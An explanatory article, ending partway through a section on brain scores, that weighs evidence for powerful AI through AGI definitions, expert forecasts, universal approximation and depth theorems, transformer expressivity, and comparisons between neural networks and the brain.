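# The evidence that AI systems will become very powerful

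## The claim, and how evidence can bear on it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does things that people need intelligence to do, such as translating a letter, finding a bug in a program or proving a theorem. For much of the field's history, programmers wrote the necessary knowledge into the software by hand. The leading systems today are neural networks, which learn their abilities from very large amounts of data. The best known are language models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI by the beginning of 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts.

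The expectation that AI will become very powerful is about as old as the field. In 1965 the economist Herbert Simon anticipated machines that could take over any human function in an organisation (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, 2019). Supporters can now point to theorems, measurements and working systems. How strongly this evidence supports the claim depends on what the claim means, and people use "very powerful" to mean at least three different things.

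### Three strengths of the claim

The weakest form of the claim is that AI will be better than the best people in some valuable fields, which has been true for years. In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) sorted AI systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. They used the label "superhuman" only for systems that outperform every human, and gave it to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and to the chess programs AlphaZero and Stockfish. All three do a clearly bounded job. People still argue about how many fields will follow and how much those fields matter.

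A stronger form is that AI will be able to do most of the cognitive work of skilled professionals, that is, the work that needs no body. The usual name for such a system is artificial general intelligence (AGI), but the people who use the name set the bar at very different heights:

- For Morris and colleagues, a "competent" AGI matches at least the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. A system that only just passed would still lose to the better half of tax lawyers at tax law.
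- *A Definition of AGI* (2025) asks for the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores systems from 0% to 100% on a list of separate mental abilities.
- The charter of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, speaks of highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.
- The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey report from June 2026, has the strictest wording. A commercial system must beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour.

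Superintelligence ranks above all of these. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word for, roughly, a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem using 2010 technology.

The third form of the claim is that AI will be able to change science and the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the funder Open Philanthropy, called this transformative AI and defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. Karnofsky also gave three more concrete descriptions, and AI that met any one of them would probably qualify. AI might do everything that human scientists do in developing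 a technology that drives such a transition. It might do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or earned more than half of the world's wages, for about what it costs to employ people. Or an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, might drive the transition itself.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone object that "comparable to the industrial revolution" is unclear, and that many writers call AI transformative when they mean something much smaller. They distinguish three kinds of change: a lasting change to one important part of life (as nuclear weapons changed war), a change that spreads through the whole economy (as electricity did), and a change in the nature of civilisation. Their plots of world output and war-making capacity over four thousand years both bend sharply upwards at the industrial revolution, and no single later technology has had so broad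 an effect. By that standard, an AI as important as electricity would fall short of the third form of the claim.

One of the three forms can be true while another is false. Karnofsky points out that AI could be transformative while lacking many human abilities, for instance if it greatly sped up a few important sciences. Conversely, an AI that can do most professional work might change the economy slowly, because firms, laws and habits change slowly. For this reason, Morris and colleagues define AGI by what a system can do, whether or not anyone has put it to work.

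### Four questions that people run together

Four questions apply to each form of the claim, and writers often treat an answer to one as if it settled the others.

One reason to think such an AI is possible in principle is that the human brain, a physical object, already does professional work. Genewein and colleagues add reasons to think that machines could go further. People can copy a digital system exactly, including everything it has learned, run it faster on better hardware, and pool the experience of many copies. They think AI is unlikely to plateau at or near human intelligence, at least for large collectives of AI systems, though physics and the theory of computation would still set limits.

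Whether present methods will get there is a separate question. CeSIA's *Scaling*, a textbook chapter from a French centre for AI safety, distinguishes two views. The strong view is that today's kinds of network will suffice, given enough size, data and computing power. The weak view is that size will remain the main driver of progress, but specific improvements in design will also be needed. Present methods also keep changing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that earlier gains had come mostly from making models larger, while recent ones came increasingly from extra training after the first stage and from computing power at the time of use. Someone who said in 2020 that larger models would not be enough may therefore turn out to be right about the methods of that time but wrong about those of 2026.

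Someone can be nearly certain that powerful AI is possible and still have very little idea when it will arrive. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel about AGI, using its own strict definition. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance of it happening by 2039. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions, gave 2047. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that progress through 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its current pace or accelerate dramatically.

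The last question is what such an AI would do in the world. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products from them, and adopting those products. Each has its own timescale, and they expect the large economic effects to take decades. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but still argue that the speed of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. Their example is medicine, where AI may well find drugs faster, but clinical trials will still take years unless someone redesigns them. By "transformative" they mean something closer to the effect of electricity than to what Karnofsky means, so part of the apparent disagreement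 is about the definition of the word. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts were split on how large the effect will be. On average, they gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will matter about as much as electricity, a 24% chance that it will compare with agriculture, and an 11% chance that it will compare with the rise of humans.

### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a long calculation on numbers that represent an input, such as a text or an image. Each unit, or artificial neuron, multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the results, and applies a simple non-linear function to the total, such as replacing any negative total with zero. The units are arranged in layers, and the output of each layer is the input of the next, until the last layer gives the answer. The weights and a few similar numbers are the network's parameters. CeSIA puts the number of parameters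 in leading models in the hundreds of billions.

No one sets the parameters by hand. They begin at random values, and training improves them. At each step a program runs some data through the network and computes the loss, a single number for how bad the output was. Calculus then gives, for every parameter at once, the slope of the loss: whether a small increase in that parameter would raise the loss or lower it, and how steeply. The program moves every parameter a little way in the direction that lowers the loss, and starts again with fresh data. The procedure is called gradient descent. If θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss and η for the size of the step, the rule is

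θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old),

where ∇L, the gradient, is the list of slopes.

A language model's data are text, which a program first cuts into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. The model predicts the next token by giving every possible token a probability. The loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The model's loss is the average over all the tokens it predicts, so lower is better. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5 after "The capital of France is", and "Paris" does come next, the loss on that token is 0.69. With a probability of 0.9, it would be 0.11.

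Training and running a model take a great deal of arithmetic. Researchers call the amount of calculation compute and count it in FLOP, which are single operations such as one multiplication or one addition. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine performs per second. A slow machine that runs for a year can perform more FLOP in total than a fast one that runs for an hour.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The result is called a base model. Much of the later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and a program adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Because it needs a score, reinforcement learning is easiest to apply to verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can check quickly, such as writing a formal proof or a program that comes with tests.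 It is harder to apply to tasks without such a check, such as writing a business strategy. The finished model can also use more or less compute on each answer, for instance by writing out many intermediate steps first. Using more of this inference compute has become an important way to get better answers in mathematics and programming.

### Four classic arguments

The approximation theorems, dating from 1989, prove that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired. If a professional's work amounts to such a function, mapping what they read and hear to what they write and say, then some network can do that work too.

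The argument from likeness to the brain is that artificial neurons loosely model real ones, and a network of real neurons produces human intelligence, so a big enough artificial network might produce it too.

Scaling laws are fitted formulas that give a model's loss as a function of its parameters, data or compute. CeSIA says they hold across many orders of magnitude. They let a company estimate how well a larger model will predict text before paying to train it.

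The scaling hypothesis is the claim that making current kinds of neural networks larger, and training them with more data and compute, is enough to produce increasingly general abilities. Its supporters point out that earlier scaling produced abilities that nobody had specifically trained the models to have, such as programming, and they expect further scaling to produce more.

The theorems and the similarity to the brain are mostly evidence about what is possible in principle, and neither can be used to predict when AI will become very powerful. Scaling laws describe present methods, but they predict loss rather than useful ability. The scaling hypothesis links the two, which makes it both the most important of the four and the easiest to doubt.

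### Weighing an observation

The strength of a piece of evidence depends on how many times more likely the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. Statisticians call this number the likelihood ratio.

Suppose a reader gives some form of the claim a 30% chance, then learns of a result that had an 80% chance of turning up if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false. In 100 cases like this, the claim would be true in 30, and the result would turn up in 24 of those. The claim would be false in the other 70, and the result would turn up in 14 of those. The claim is therefore true in 24 of the 38 cases with the result, or about 63%. A shorter way to calculate this is to multiply the starting odds of 30 to 70 by four, because the result is four times as likely if the claim is true, which gives 120 to 70. A sceptic who began at 5% would reach only about 17% on the same evidence,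 so two people can agree on how strong the evidence is and still disagree about the claim.

A fact that would hold whether or not the claim is true has a likelihood ratio of one, so it doesn't change the estimate of anyone who already accepted it. A theorem about what networks can represent is an example, because it is true even if nobody ever builds a powerful AI. It can still remove an objection. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that networks can't represent the skills in question, and would give the claim 30% if they were sure networks could. Their estimate starts at 15%. A proof that networks can represent those skills raises it to 30%, but no further.

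The ratio also depends on which form of the claim we are weighing. An AI proving hard theorems is strong evidence that AI will surpass the best people in some valuable fields. It is weaker evidence that AI will do most professional work, because we would expect the same proofs if present methods worked well only on tasks whose results can be checked automatically. Kapoor and colleagues believe that the gap between AI's performance on such tasks and on other work is growing. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents had produced. Success on long, messy jobs with no automatic check would be stronger evidence for the broader claim, because it would be harder to explain if that claim were false.

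If a steady fall in loss supports the claim, then a curve that flattened early would have counted against it. Someone who would have explained away the flattening should not treat the fall as strong evidence. We also can't simply multiply the ratios from results that share a cause. When a single larger model raises the scores on ten tests at once, the ten results may amount to little more than one observation. Treating them as ten separate fourfold increases in the odds would turn odds of 30 to 70 into near certainty.

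## What the universal approximation theorems prove

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that the simplest neural networks cannot compute some simple functions. They studied the perceptron, a single unit with no layer between it and the input. It outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant is at least zero, and 0 otherwise.

A perceptron cannot compute exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Call the weights w₁ and w₂ and the constant b. Inputs of 0 and 0 must give 0, so b is negative. Inputs of 1 and 0 must give 1, and so must 0 and 1, so w₁ + b and w₂ + b are both at least zero. Adding these two sums gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≥ 0, and because b is negative, w₁ + w₂ + b must be positive. The perceptron therefore outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, but the correct output is 0.

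Adding a middle layer, called a hidden layer, solves the problem. In the version in Mukherjee and Talukdar's *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026), one hidden unit checks whether at least one input is 1, another checks that the inputs are not both 1, and the output unit checks that both conditions hold. Minsky and Papert left open how much more hidden layers could do. By the late 1980s, networks with hidden layers were doing well in many applications. In *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989) asked whether these successes reflected some deep capability or were "merely flukes".

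### The theorem and its conditions

A network with one hidden layer of m units computes

F(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂·x + b₂) + … + a_mσ(w_m·x + b_m).

The input x is a list of d numbers, and w₁·x is a weighted sum of them. The non-linear function σ is called the activation function, and the a's, w's and b's are the parameters.

Let f be any continuous function on a closed, bounded region of inputs, and let ε be any tolerance above zero. The universal approximation theorem guarantees that, for some number of units m and some choice of parameters, |F(x) − f(x)| < ε at every point x in the region.

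Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved this for inputs between 0 and 1 and for any continuous σ that approaches 0 far to the left and 1 far to the right. Hornik and colleagues independently proved it for any closed, bounded region and any σ that climbs from 0 to 1, even in jumps. Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*, then showed that, apart from some very irregular functions, the activation functions that work are all those that are not polynomials. Polynomials fail because adding units cannot raise the degree of the sum above that of σ. If σ has degree 3, for example, every sum of its copies has degree at most 3.

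The theorem requires a continuous function and a bounded region. A function is continuous if small enough changes in the input make only small changes in the output. If a function jumps, a continuous network must be wrong near the jump, though Cybenko proved that the part of the region where it is wrong can be made as small as we like. To see why the region must be bounded, suppose there is one input and σ replaces negative totals with zero, as in many modern networks. The graph of F is then a line with finitely many bends, and it is straight beyond the last one. Any such F differs from sin x by at least 1 somewhere on the number line, which is no better than answering zero every time. The theorem puts no limit on the number of units or the size of the parameters.

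The restriction to continuous functions doesn't matter when the input is text, because there are only finitely many texts up to a given length, and a continuous function can take any values at finitely many separate points. It also doesn't matter that people answer the same question differently on different days. The probability of each answer is still a function of the question and its context, and a language model outputs probabilities.

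### Building a curve from straight pieces

Cybenko assumes that there is a continuous function networks cannot approximate, and derives a contradiction. His proof therefore doesn't show how to build the approximating network. For functions of a single input, though, we can build one directly.

Write ReLU(z) for the function that is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The unit ReLU(x − t) outputs nothing until x reaches t, and then rises at a slope of 1. Adding a multiple of it to a curve leaves everything to the left of t alone and bends the curve at t. To copy a function f, mark evenly spaced points t₀, t₁, …, tₙ along the interval, a distance h apart, and join the points of the graph above them with straight lines. If sᵢ is the slope of the line that starts at tᵢ, the joined-up curve is

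F(x) = f(t₀) + s₀ReLU(x − t₀) + (s₁ − s₀)ReLU(x − t₁) + … + (sₙ₋₁ − sₙ₋₂)ReLU(x − tₙ₋₁).

Each straight piece requires one unit. A continuous function on a closed, bounded interval varies by less than ε over any short enough piece. The straight line over that piece stays between the function's values at the two ends, so short enough pieces keep the error below ε everywhere.

For a smooth function we can work out how many pieces this takes. If the second derivative of f is never larger than M in size, the gap between the curve and the line joining its points at tᵢ and tᵢ₊₁ is at most M(x − tᵢ)(tᵢ₊₁ − x)/2. This bound is largest at the midpoint, where it equals Mh²/8 for a piece of width h. For sin x on [0, 2π], M is 1, so the error stays within 0.01 if h²/8 ≤ 0.01, which allows h to be about 0.283. Dividing the interval's length, about 6.283, by this width gives 22.2, so 23 pieces are enough.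 Making the error a hundred times smaller takes only about ten times as many pieces, 223.

Mukherjee and Talukdar prove the one-dimensional theorem with flat steps instead of sloping lines. Their construction would use 629 units to approximate sin x to within 0.01, which makes it 27 times the size of the network built from sloping lines. Both networks are valid examples of the theorem.

### The cost of many inputs

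The same idea works with more inputs, but the number of pieces grows exponentially. If each input's range is cut into tenths, one input gives 10 pieces, two give 100, and 100 give 10¹⁰⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Even a small black-and-white picture, 28 pixels by 28, has 784 inputs. In 1989, Cybenko suspected that most approximation problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms".

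A cleverer construction would not remove the problem, because continuity alone allows a function to do something different in every cell. A method that must work for every continuous function therefore has to handle each cell separately. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, gives this explanation and describes the grid method as essentially a lookup table.

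Lookup tables and polynomials are also universal approximators. Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded interval, and the same holds for functions with many inputs. Leshno and colleagues show that networks can approximate every polynomial, then use Weierstrass's theorem to extend the result to continuous functions. Nobody expects a polynomial, even one of very high degree, to perform a task like drafting a contract, so if neural networks deserve more confidence than polynomials, it must be for some reason other than universality.

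One possible reason is that networks can be much cheaper for functions with some structure. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, considered functions made by adding up waves. Let C be the total strength of the waves in a function, with each wave weighted by its frequency, so that a function with many rapid wiggles has a large C. On a ball of radius r, a network with one hidden layer of n units can achieve an average squared error of at most

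(2rC)²/n.

The number of inputs does not appear in the exponent. Barron writes the function as an average over infinitely many possible units and picks n of them at random. As in an opinion poll, the squared error of the sample's average shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

Methods whose building blocks are fixed in advance, such as polynomials up to a fixed degree, can adjust only the coefficients, and they do much worse. For every such method, there are functions in Barron's class on which the squared error shrinks no faster than (1/n)^(2/d), where d is the number of inputs. With 100 inputs, halving Barron's bound takes twice as many units, while halving the bound for fixed building blocks takes 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) times as many. A network avoids this limit by adjusting the units themselves to fit the function.

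Barron also pointed out that C can itself grow exponentially with the number of inputs, in which case the network is as impractically large as before. But he found many kinds of function for which C grows slowly, and showed that some ways of combining them keep that growth slow. No theorem establishes whether C grows slowly for the function from a client's documents to good legal advice.

### What extra layers add

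Some functions require far more units in a network with few layers than in one with many. The tent function on [0, 1] climbs from 0 to 1 over the first half of the interval and drops back to 0 over the second half. Two units compute it as 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − ½). Feeding its output into a second copy produces two tents side by side, because the second copy's input rises to 1 and falls back to 0 as x moves from 0 to 1. Each further layer doubles the number of tents, so ten layers of two units produce 512 tents, with 1,024 straight pieces. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit can add only one bend, so the same curve takes at least 1,023 units instead of 20.

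*Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) proves a general version of this observation. For every whole number k, there is a function that a narrow network with 2k³ + 8 layers computes exactly. A ReLU network with k or fewer layers needs more than 2ᵏ units to approximate that function even roughly. When k is 20, the deep network has about 24,000 units, while a 20-layer network would need more than a million.

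These functions zigzag so steeply that they are unlike most functions people want to learn. *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (Eldan and Shamir, 2015) gives a gentler example, a function that depends almost entirely on the input's distance from the origin. A network with two hidden layers can approximate it easily. The first layer approximates the square of each input, and the second applies a one-dimensional curve to the sum of the squares, which is the squared distance. With only one hidden layer, the number of units must grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

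Much less is certain about very deep networks and well-behaved functions. *Size and Depth Separation in Approximating Benign Functions with Neural Networks* (2021) shows that proving some well-behaved function is beyond every reasonably small six-layer network would also solve a famously hard problem about the limits of circuits, one that a whole family of standard proof methods probably cannot solve. People build networks with dozens of layers because they work well in practice, and the theory only partly explains why they do.

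### From a network that exists to one that works

Zhao lists three requirements for a capable system: a good network has to exist, training has to find it, and the network that training finds has to work on data it has not seen. The approximation theorems address only the first. Leshno and colleagues wrote that their paper did not concern learning. Hornik and colleagues attributed any failure in practice to too few units, inadequate learning, or an output that the input did not fully determine, and the first two causes cover a great many possible failures.

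Training could easily have been the obstacle, but in practice gradient descent usually doesn't get stuck at a poor solution. The loss of a simple statistical model, as a function of its parameters, is often shaped like a bowl, and gradient descent reaches the bottom by following the slope downhill. The loss of a deep network has many dips, plateaus and saddle points, where the ground rises in some directions and falls in others. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) observe in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* that, by classical reasoning, gradient descent should get stuck in a poor dip.

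Researchers have two partial explanations for why training finds good solutions. First, in networks with very many parameters, bad local minima seem to be rare compared with saddle points, and the randomness of training on small batches of data helps gradient descent leave a saddle point. Second, when a network has far more parameters than training examples, its good solutions appear to form large connected regions, which are easier to find than isolated points. For some very wide networks, mathematicians have proved that gradient descent reaches the lowest possible loss in reasonable time. But training also succeeds on networks that don't meet the assumptions of these proofs, so the best evidence that training works is still its long record of success in practice.

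A perfect score on the training data doesn't show that a network will do well on new data, because the network may have memorised the examples. Hornik and colleagues proved that a network with n hidden units can match any n examples exactly, even if someone assigned the answers by tossing a coin.

A sceptic could also cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996, to argue that a general learner is impossible. Suppose the input is three yes-or-no answers, so there are eight possible inputs, and the right output is also yes or no. A learner has seen the right output for six of the inputs, which leaves four ways to fill in the other two. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both right in one of the four cases, one right in two cases and none right in the last. On average it gets half of them right, the same as guessing. This is true of every learning method and any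 number of inputs. Averaged over all possible ways the world could be, no method beats any other on examples it has not seen.

The weak point of this argument is that it averages over all possibilities, and nearly all of them are noise. Of all the ways to attach yes-or-no labels to 1,000 examples, fewer than one in 2¹⁰⁰ has a description shorter than 900 bits. Real data are much more regular. Neighbouring dots in a photograph tend to have similar colours, and sentences follow grammar. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023), Micah Goldblum and colleagues argue that real data sets and neural networks share a strong tendency towards simplicity. They found that networks designed for images could compress the labels of data that had nothing to do with images, and that language models gave higher probability to simpler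 sequences even when their parameters were still random. If they are right, one method can do well on many real problems even though it does no better than chance when averaged over all possible ones.

Andrew Gordon Wilson extends this reply in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), arguing that a good learner should be able to represent almost anything but should prefer simple explanations when they fit the data. Lavie and colleagues show the effect by fitting polynomials of increasing degree to noisy samples of a smooth curve. The error on new points first falls, then rises to a peak when there are as many terms as samples. It then falls again, although the polynomial now passes through every noisy point. Of the polynomials that do so, gradient descent started from zero finds the one with the smallest coefficients. With the usual scaling of the terms, this polynomial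 uses low degrees for the main shape and only a little of the high degrees to fit the noise.

This counters the claim that general learning is impossible. It does not show that the simple solutions networks tend to learn have the kind of simplicity found in good engineering or good medicine. Only testing networks on such work can determine whether they do.

### What a transformer can compute

Today's language models are transformers, a design from 2017 in which the calculation for each token can draw on the results for other tokens at every layer. The classic theorems are about simpler networks, but similar results hold for transformers. Chulhee Yun and colleagues, in *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?* (2020), proved that transformers can approximate any continuous function from sequences of a fixed length to sequences of the same length, if the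 input includes each item's position. Their construction uses small layers, but the number of layers grows exponentially with the length of the sequence.

A real model has a fixed number of layers, which limits what it can do in one pass (the calculation that produces a single token). A longer input gives the model more to calculate in parallel, but no more sequential steps. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal made this limit precise in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023). They proved that if the numbers inside the model have a realistic, limited precision, circuits of a fixed depth can do everything the model does in one pass. The gates in these circuits do little more than count how many of their inputs are on.

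A patient person with a pencil can easily work out where each of five cups ends up after a long list of swaps. If a widely held conjecture in circuit complexity is right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can do this correctly in one pass for lists of every length.

A model can also keep track of the cups by writing down their positions after each swap. Each new line then depends only on the line before it and one more swap, which is easy to work out in one pass. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2024) shows how much writing down steps extends what transformers can compute. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the gain is slight. If it grows in proportion to the length, a transformer can handle the cups and every other task that needs a fixed amount of memory. If it can grow as any polynomial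 of the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time, the usual definition of a feasible calculation.

A language model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, but it can do more calculation by writing more tokens. The limit per token therefore doesn't prove that a model can never do some task, provided the model can write as much as it needs. Reasoning models rely on this when they produce long workings before they answer.

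These results again show what some choice of parameters could do, not whether training would find it. In *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (2023), Eran Malach proved that even a linear next-token predictor, which is far simpler than a transformer, can learn any function that a computer can calculate efficiently, as long as its training text includes the intermediate steps. Each step is then a small prediction problem that is easy to learn.

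Malach's theorem comes closer than the older ones to describing a working system, because it covers both the existence of a good predictor and the training that finds it. Its weakness is that the training data must include the intermediate steps, and people rarely write down all their reasoning when they diagnose a patient or judge a business plan. The theorem also suggests that much of a language model's power could come from training on worked-out steps, and less from the network's particular design.

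### Attempts to prove that learning must fail

Some researchers have tried to prove that learning cannot produce human-like intelligence. The best-known attempt is *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), by Iris van Rooij and colleagues. They imagine an engineer who can use any learning method and draw unlimited samples of situations paired with human behaviour. The engineer must find a program of limited length whose behaviour is acceptable more often than chance, by a meaningful margin. They argue that this task is intractable, meaning that the time required would grow faster than any polynomial as the problem grew, so no realistic amount of computing power would be enough. Their proof shows that a fast method for this task would also give a fast method for another problem that complexity theorists already consider intractable.

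Michael Guerzhoy's *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) points out a gap in the argument. The original paper's abstract and introduction are about samples of human behaviour, but its proof allows the samples to come from any distribution that a computer can generate quickly. The proof therefore shows only that no fast method succeeds on all such distributions. Human behaviour is one particular distribution, and it may be much easier than the hardest ones. Similarly, no known method can quickly find the shortest tour for every set of cities, yet programs have found the shortest tours through thousands of real towns.

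The mistake resembles the one in the sceptical use of the no-free-lunch theorem, since both arguments apply a result about all possible data to the data that people produce. To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behaviour precisely and show that it is hard to learn for systems with the inductive biases of real networks. Guerzhoy thinks any proof of this kind faces fundamental barriers, and agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable either.

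Landgrebe and Smith (2026) raise a different objection in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They report that defenders of present-day AI cite the universal approximation theorems against them. They reject this argument because they think people and their surroundings are complex systems that keep changing in ways no model can capture, so averages taken from the past are a poor guide to the future. They are right that the theorems don't answer this objection. The theorems assume a fixed function on a fixed region, so a network that matched last year's function perfectly could be wrong this year if the function has changed.

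But to establish their conclusion that AGI is mathematically impossible, Landgrebe and Smith would also have to show that professional work depends on modeling the whole complex system, and human professionals don't seem to do that. A tax lawyer copes with a new tax law by reading it, and a language model can also receive the law as part of its input. It can then give good advice about the law as it stands without predicting the future of a whole society.

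The approximation theorems settled the question that Minsky and Papert left open. They also remove the objection that neural networks cannot even represent a professional's skill, as long as that skill consists of mapping inputs to outputs. But the theorems apply equally to the small networks of 1989 and to today's models, so they cannot explain why today's models can do so much more, or predict what later ones will do.

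## How closely artificial networks resemble the brain

The approximation theorems put no limit on how large a network may have to be. The human brain is evidence that a manageable size can be enough. It is a network of roughly 86 billion cells, weighs about 1.5 kilograms, and can learn law, medicine or mathematics. The argument from the brain has four steps:

1. A brain is a network of fairly simple units, the neurons, which pass signals to one another through connections of different strengths.
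2. Some brains are intelligent, and their intelligence comes from the activity of this network.
3. Artificial networks share the features of the brain that matter for intelligence.
4. A large enough artificial network, suitably trained, can therefore be intelligent too.

Few researchers reject the first two steps. The third is the hard one, because nobody has a complete list of the features that matter.

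### What a person can do in a fraction of a second

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a version of the argument based on the speed of neurons in an interview with Beyer (2015), *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*. People recognise a face or a spoken word almost at once, even though neurons are slow. A neuron needs very roughly ten milliseconds to gather its inputs and fire, so in a tenth of a second a signal can pass through only about ten neurons in a row. The brain therefore has time for only about ten steps, with huge numbers of neurons working in parallel. A ten-layer network also takes ten steps, so if an artificial neuron can do about as much as a real one, some large ten-layer network can do anything a person can do in a tenth of a second.

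The argument led to a successful prediction. Sutskever told Beyer that this belief motivated his work with Alex Krizhevsky on image recognition. They trained larger networks than anyone had before, and got much better results than any rival method.

The argument is weakest in comparing artificial neurons to real ones, which Sutskever himself called "a faint analogy". The branches and proteins of a real neuron also process information, and *Of mice and men*, a comparison of brain tissue, found that human neurons have significantly more branches than mouse neurons. But this objection changes the number of layers needed more than it changes the conclusion. If it took seven layers to imitate one real neuron, the ten-layer network would need 70, and some language models had 96 by 2022.

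The argument also covers only quick judgements. *The Future of AI* (2024), a blogger's summary of a talk Sutskever gave that December, reports that the original hypothesis was about tasks that take a person a fraction of a second. CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI reasoning* quotes him as saying in the same talk that deep learning had mostly been copying human intuition, and that reasoning was different. Drafting a contract, by contrast, takes a person hours. A language model can go beyond a single quick judgement by writing down intermediate steps, but then it has to keep its errors from accumulating.

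### The human brain as a scaled-up primate brain

If human intelligence depended on a design found in no other animal, a network that copied only the general features of brains might miss what matters most. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel has argued that the human brain has no such design, at least in its number of cells. Her laboratory estimates that number by turning brain tissue into a suspension of free nuclei and counting the nuclei in samples of it.

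Neuron counts show that brain size rises faster with the number of neurons in some groups of animals than in others. Herculano-Houzel explains in a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) that a rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times as large, because the neurons are also bigger, whereas a primate brain with ten times as many is only 10 or 11 times as large. A rodent brain of human size would have about 12 billion neurons. The human brain has about 86 billion, as expected for a primate brain of its size. In *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009), she reported that the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer, holds 19% of the brain's neurons, a share similar to that in other mammals.

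| Animal | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Gorilla | 33 billion | 9 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 28 billion | 6–7 billion |
| African elephant | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |

The cortical figures for apes come from Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region*, and the figure for the elephant comes from *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*. The elephant has three times as many neurons as a person, but *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) found that 97.5% of them are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement. The location of neurons evidently matters as well as their number.

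People who expect larger networks to be more intelligent find it encouraging that evolution went from an ape's abilities to a human's with about three times as many neurons and, as far as cell counts can show, the same basic brain design. But the counts are uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that the figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain comes from four men's brains, which are compatible with an average from 73 to 99 billion. A second study, of five women's brains, suggests 61 to 73 billion. The totals for chimpanzees and gorillas are predictions from the primate rule, so they can't be used as evidence for it.

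The counts also don't show that extra neurons caused the extra intelligence. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, reports that the number of cortical neurons varies between people by 100% or more. Some of this variation may be counting error, but it is as large as the gap between an average human and a gorilla, and nobody thinks that people at the low end have gorilla-level intelligence. Humans also have language, a long childhood, and the accumulated knowledge of earlier generations, which may contribute to their intelligence.

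### How researchers compute a brain score

Cell counts can't show whether an artificial network works in the way a brain does. To test that, researchers compare the activity of the two. They show the same pictures or sentences to a network and to a person or monkey, and record both. For part of the material, they fit a linear regression that predicts the response at each place in the brain as a weighted sum of the activity of the network's units. They then use the same weights to predict the brain's responses to the rest of the material, and calculate the correlation r between prediction and measurement. Because brain recordings are noisy, even a perfect model could not reach a correlation of 1. The score is therefore

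brain score = r / ceiling,

where the ceiling is an estimate of the highest correlation that the noise allows. With a correlation of 0.16 and a ceiling of 0.32, the score is 50%. Researchers usually report the layer of the network that does best, averaged over many places in the brain.

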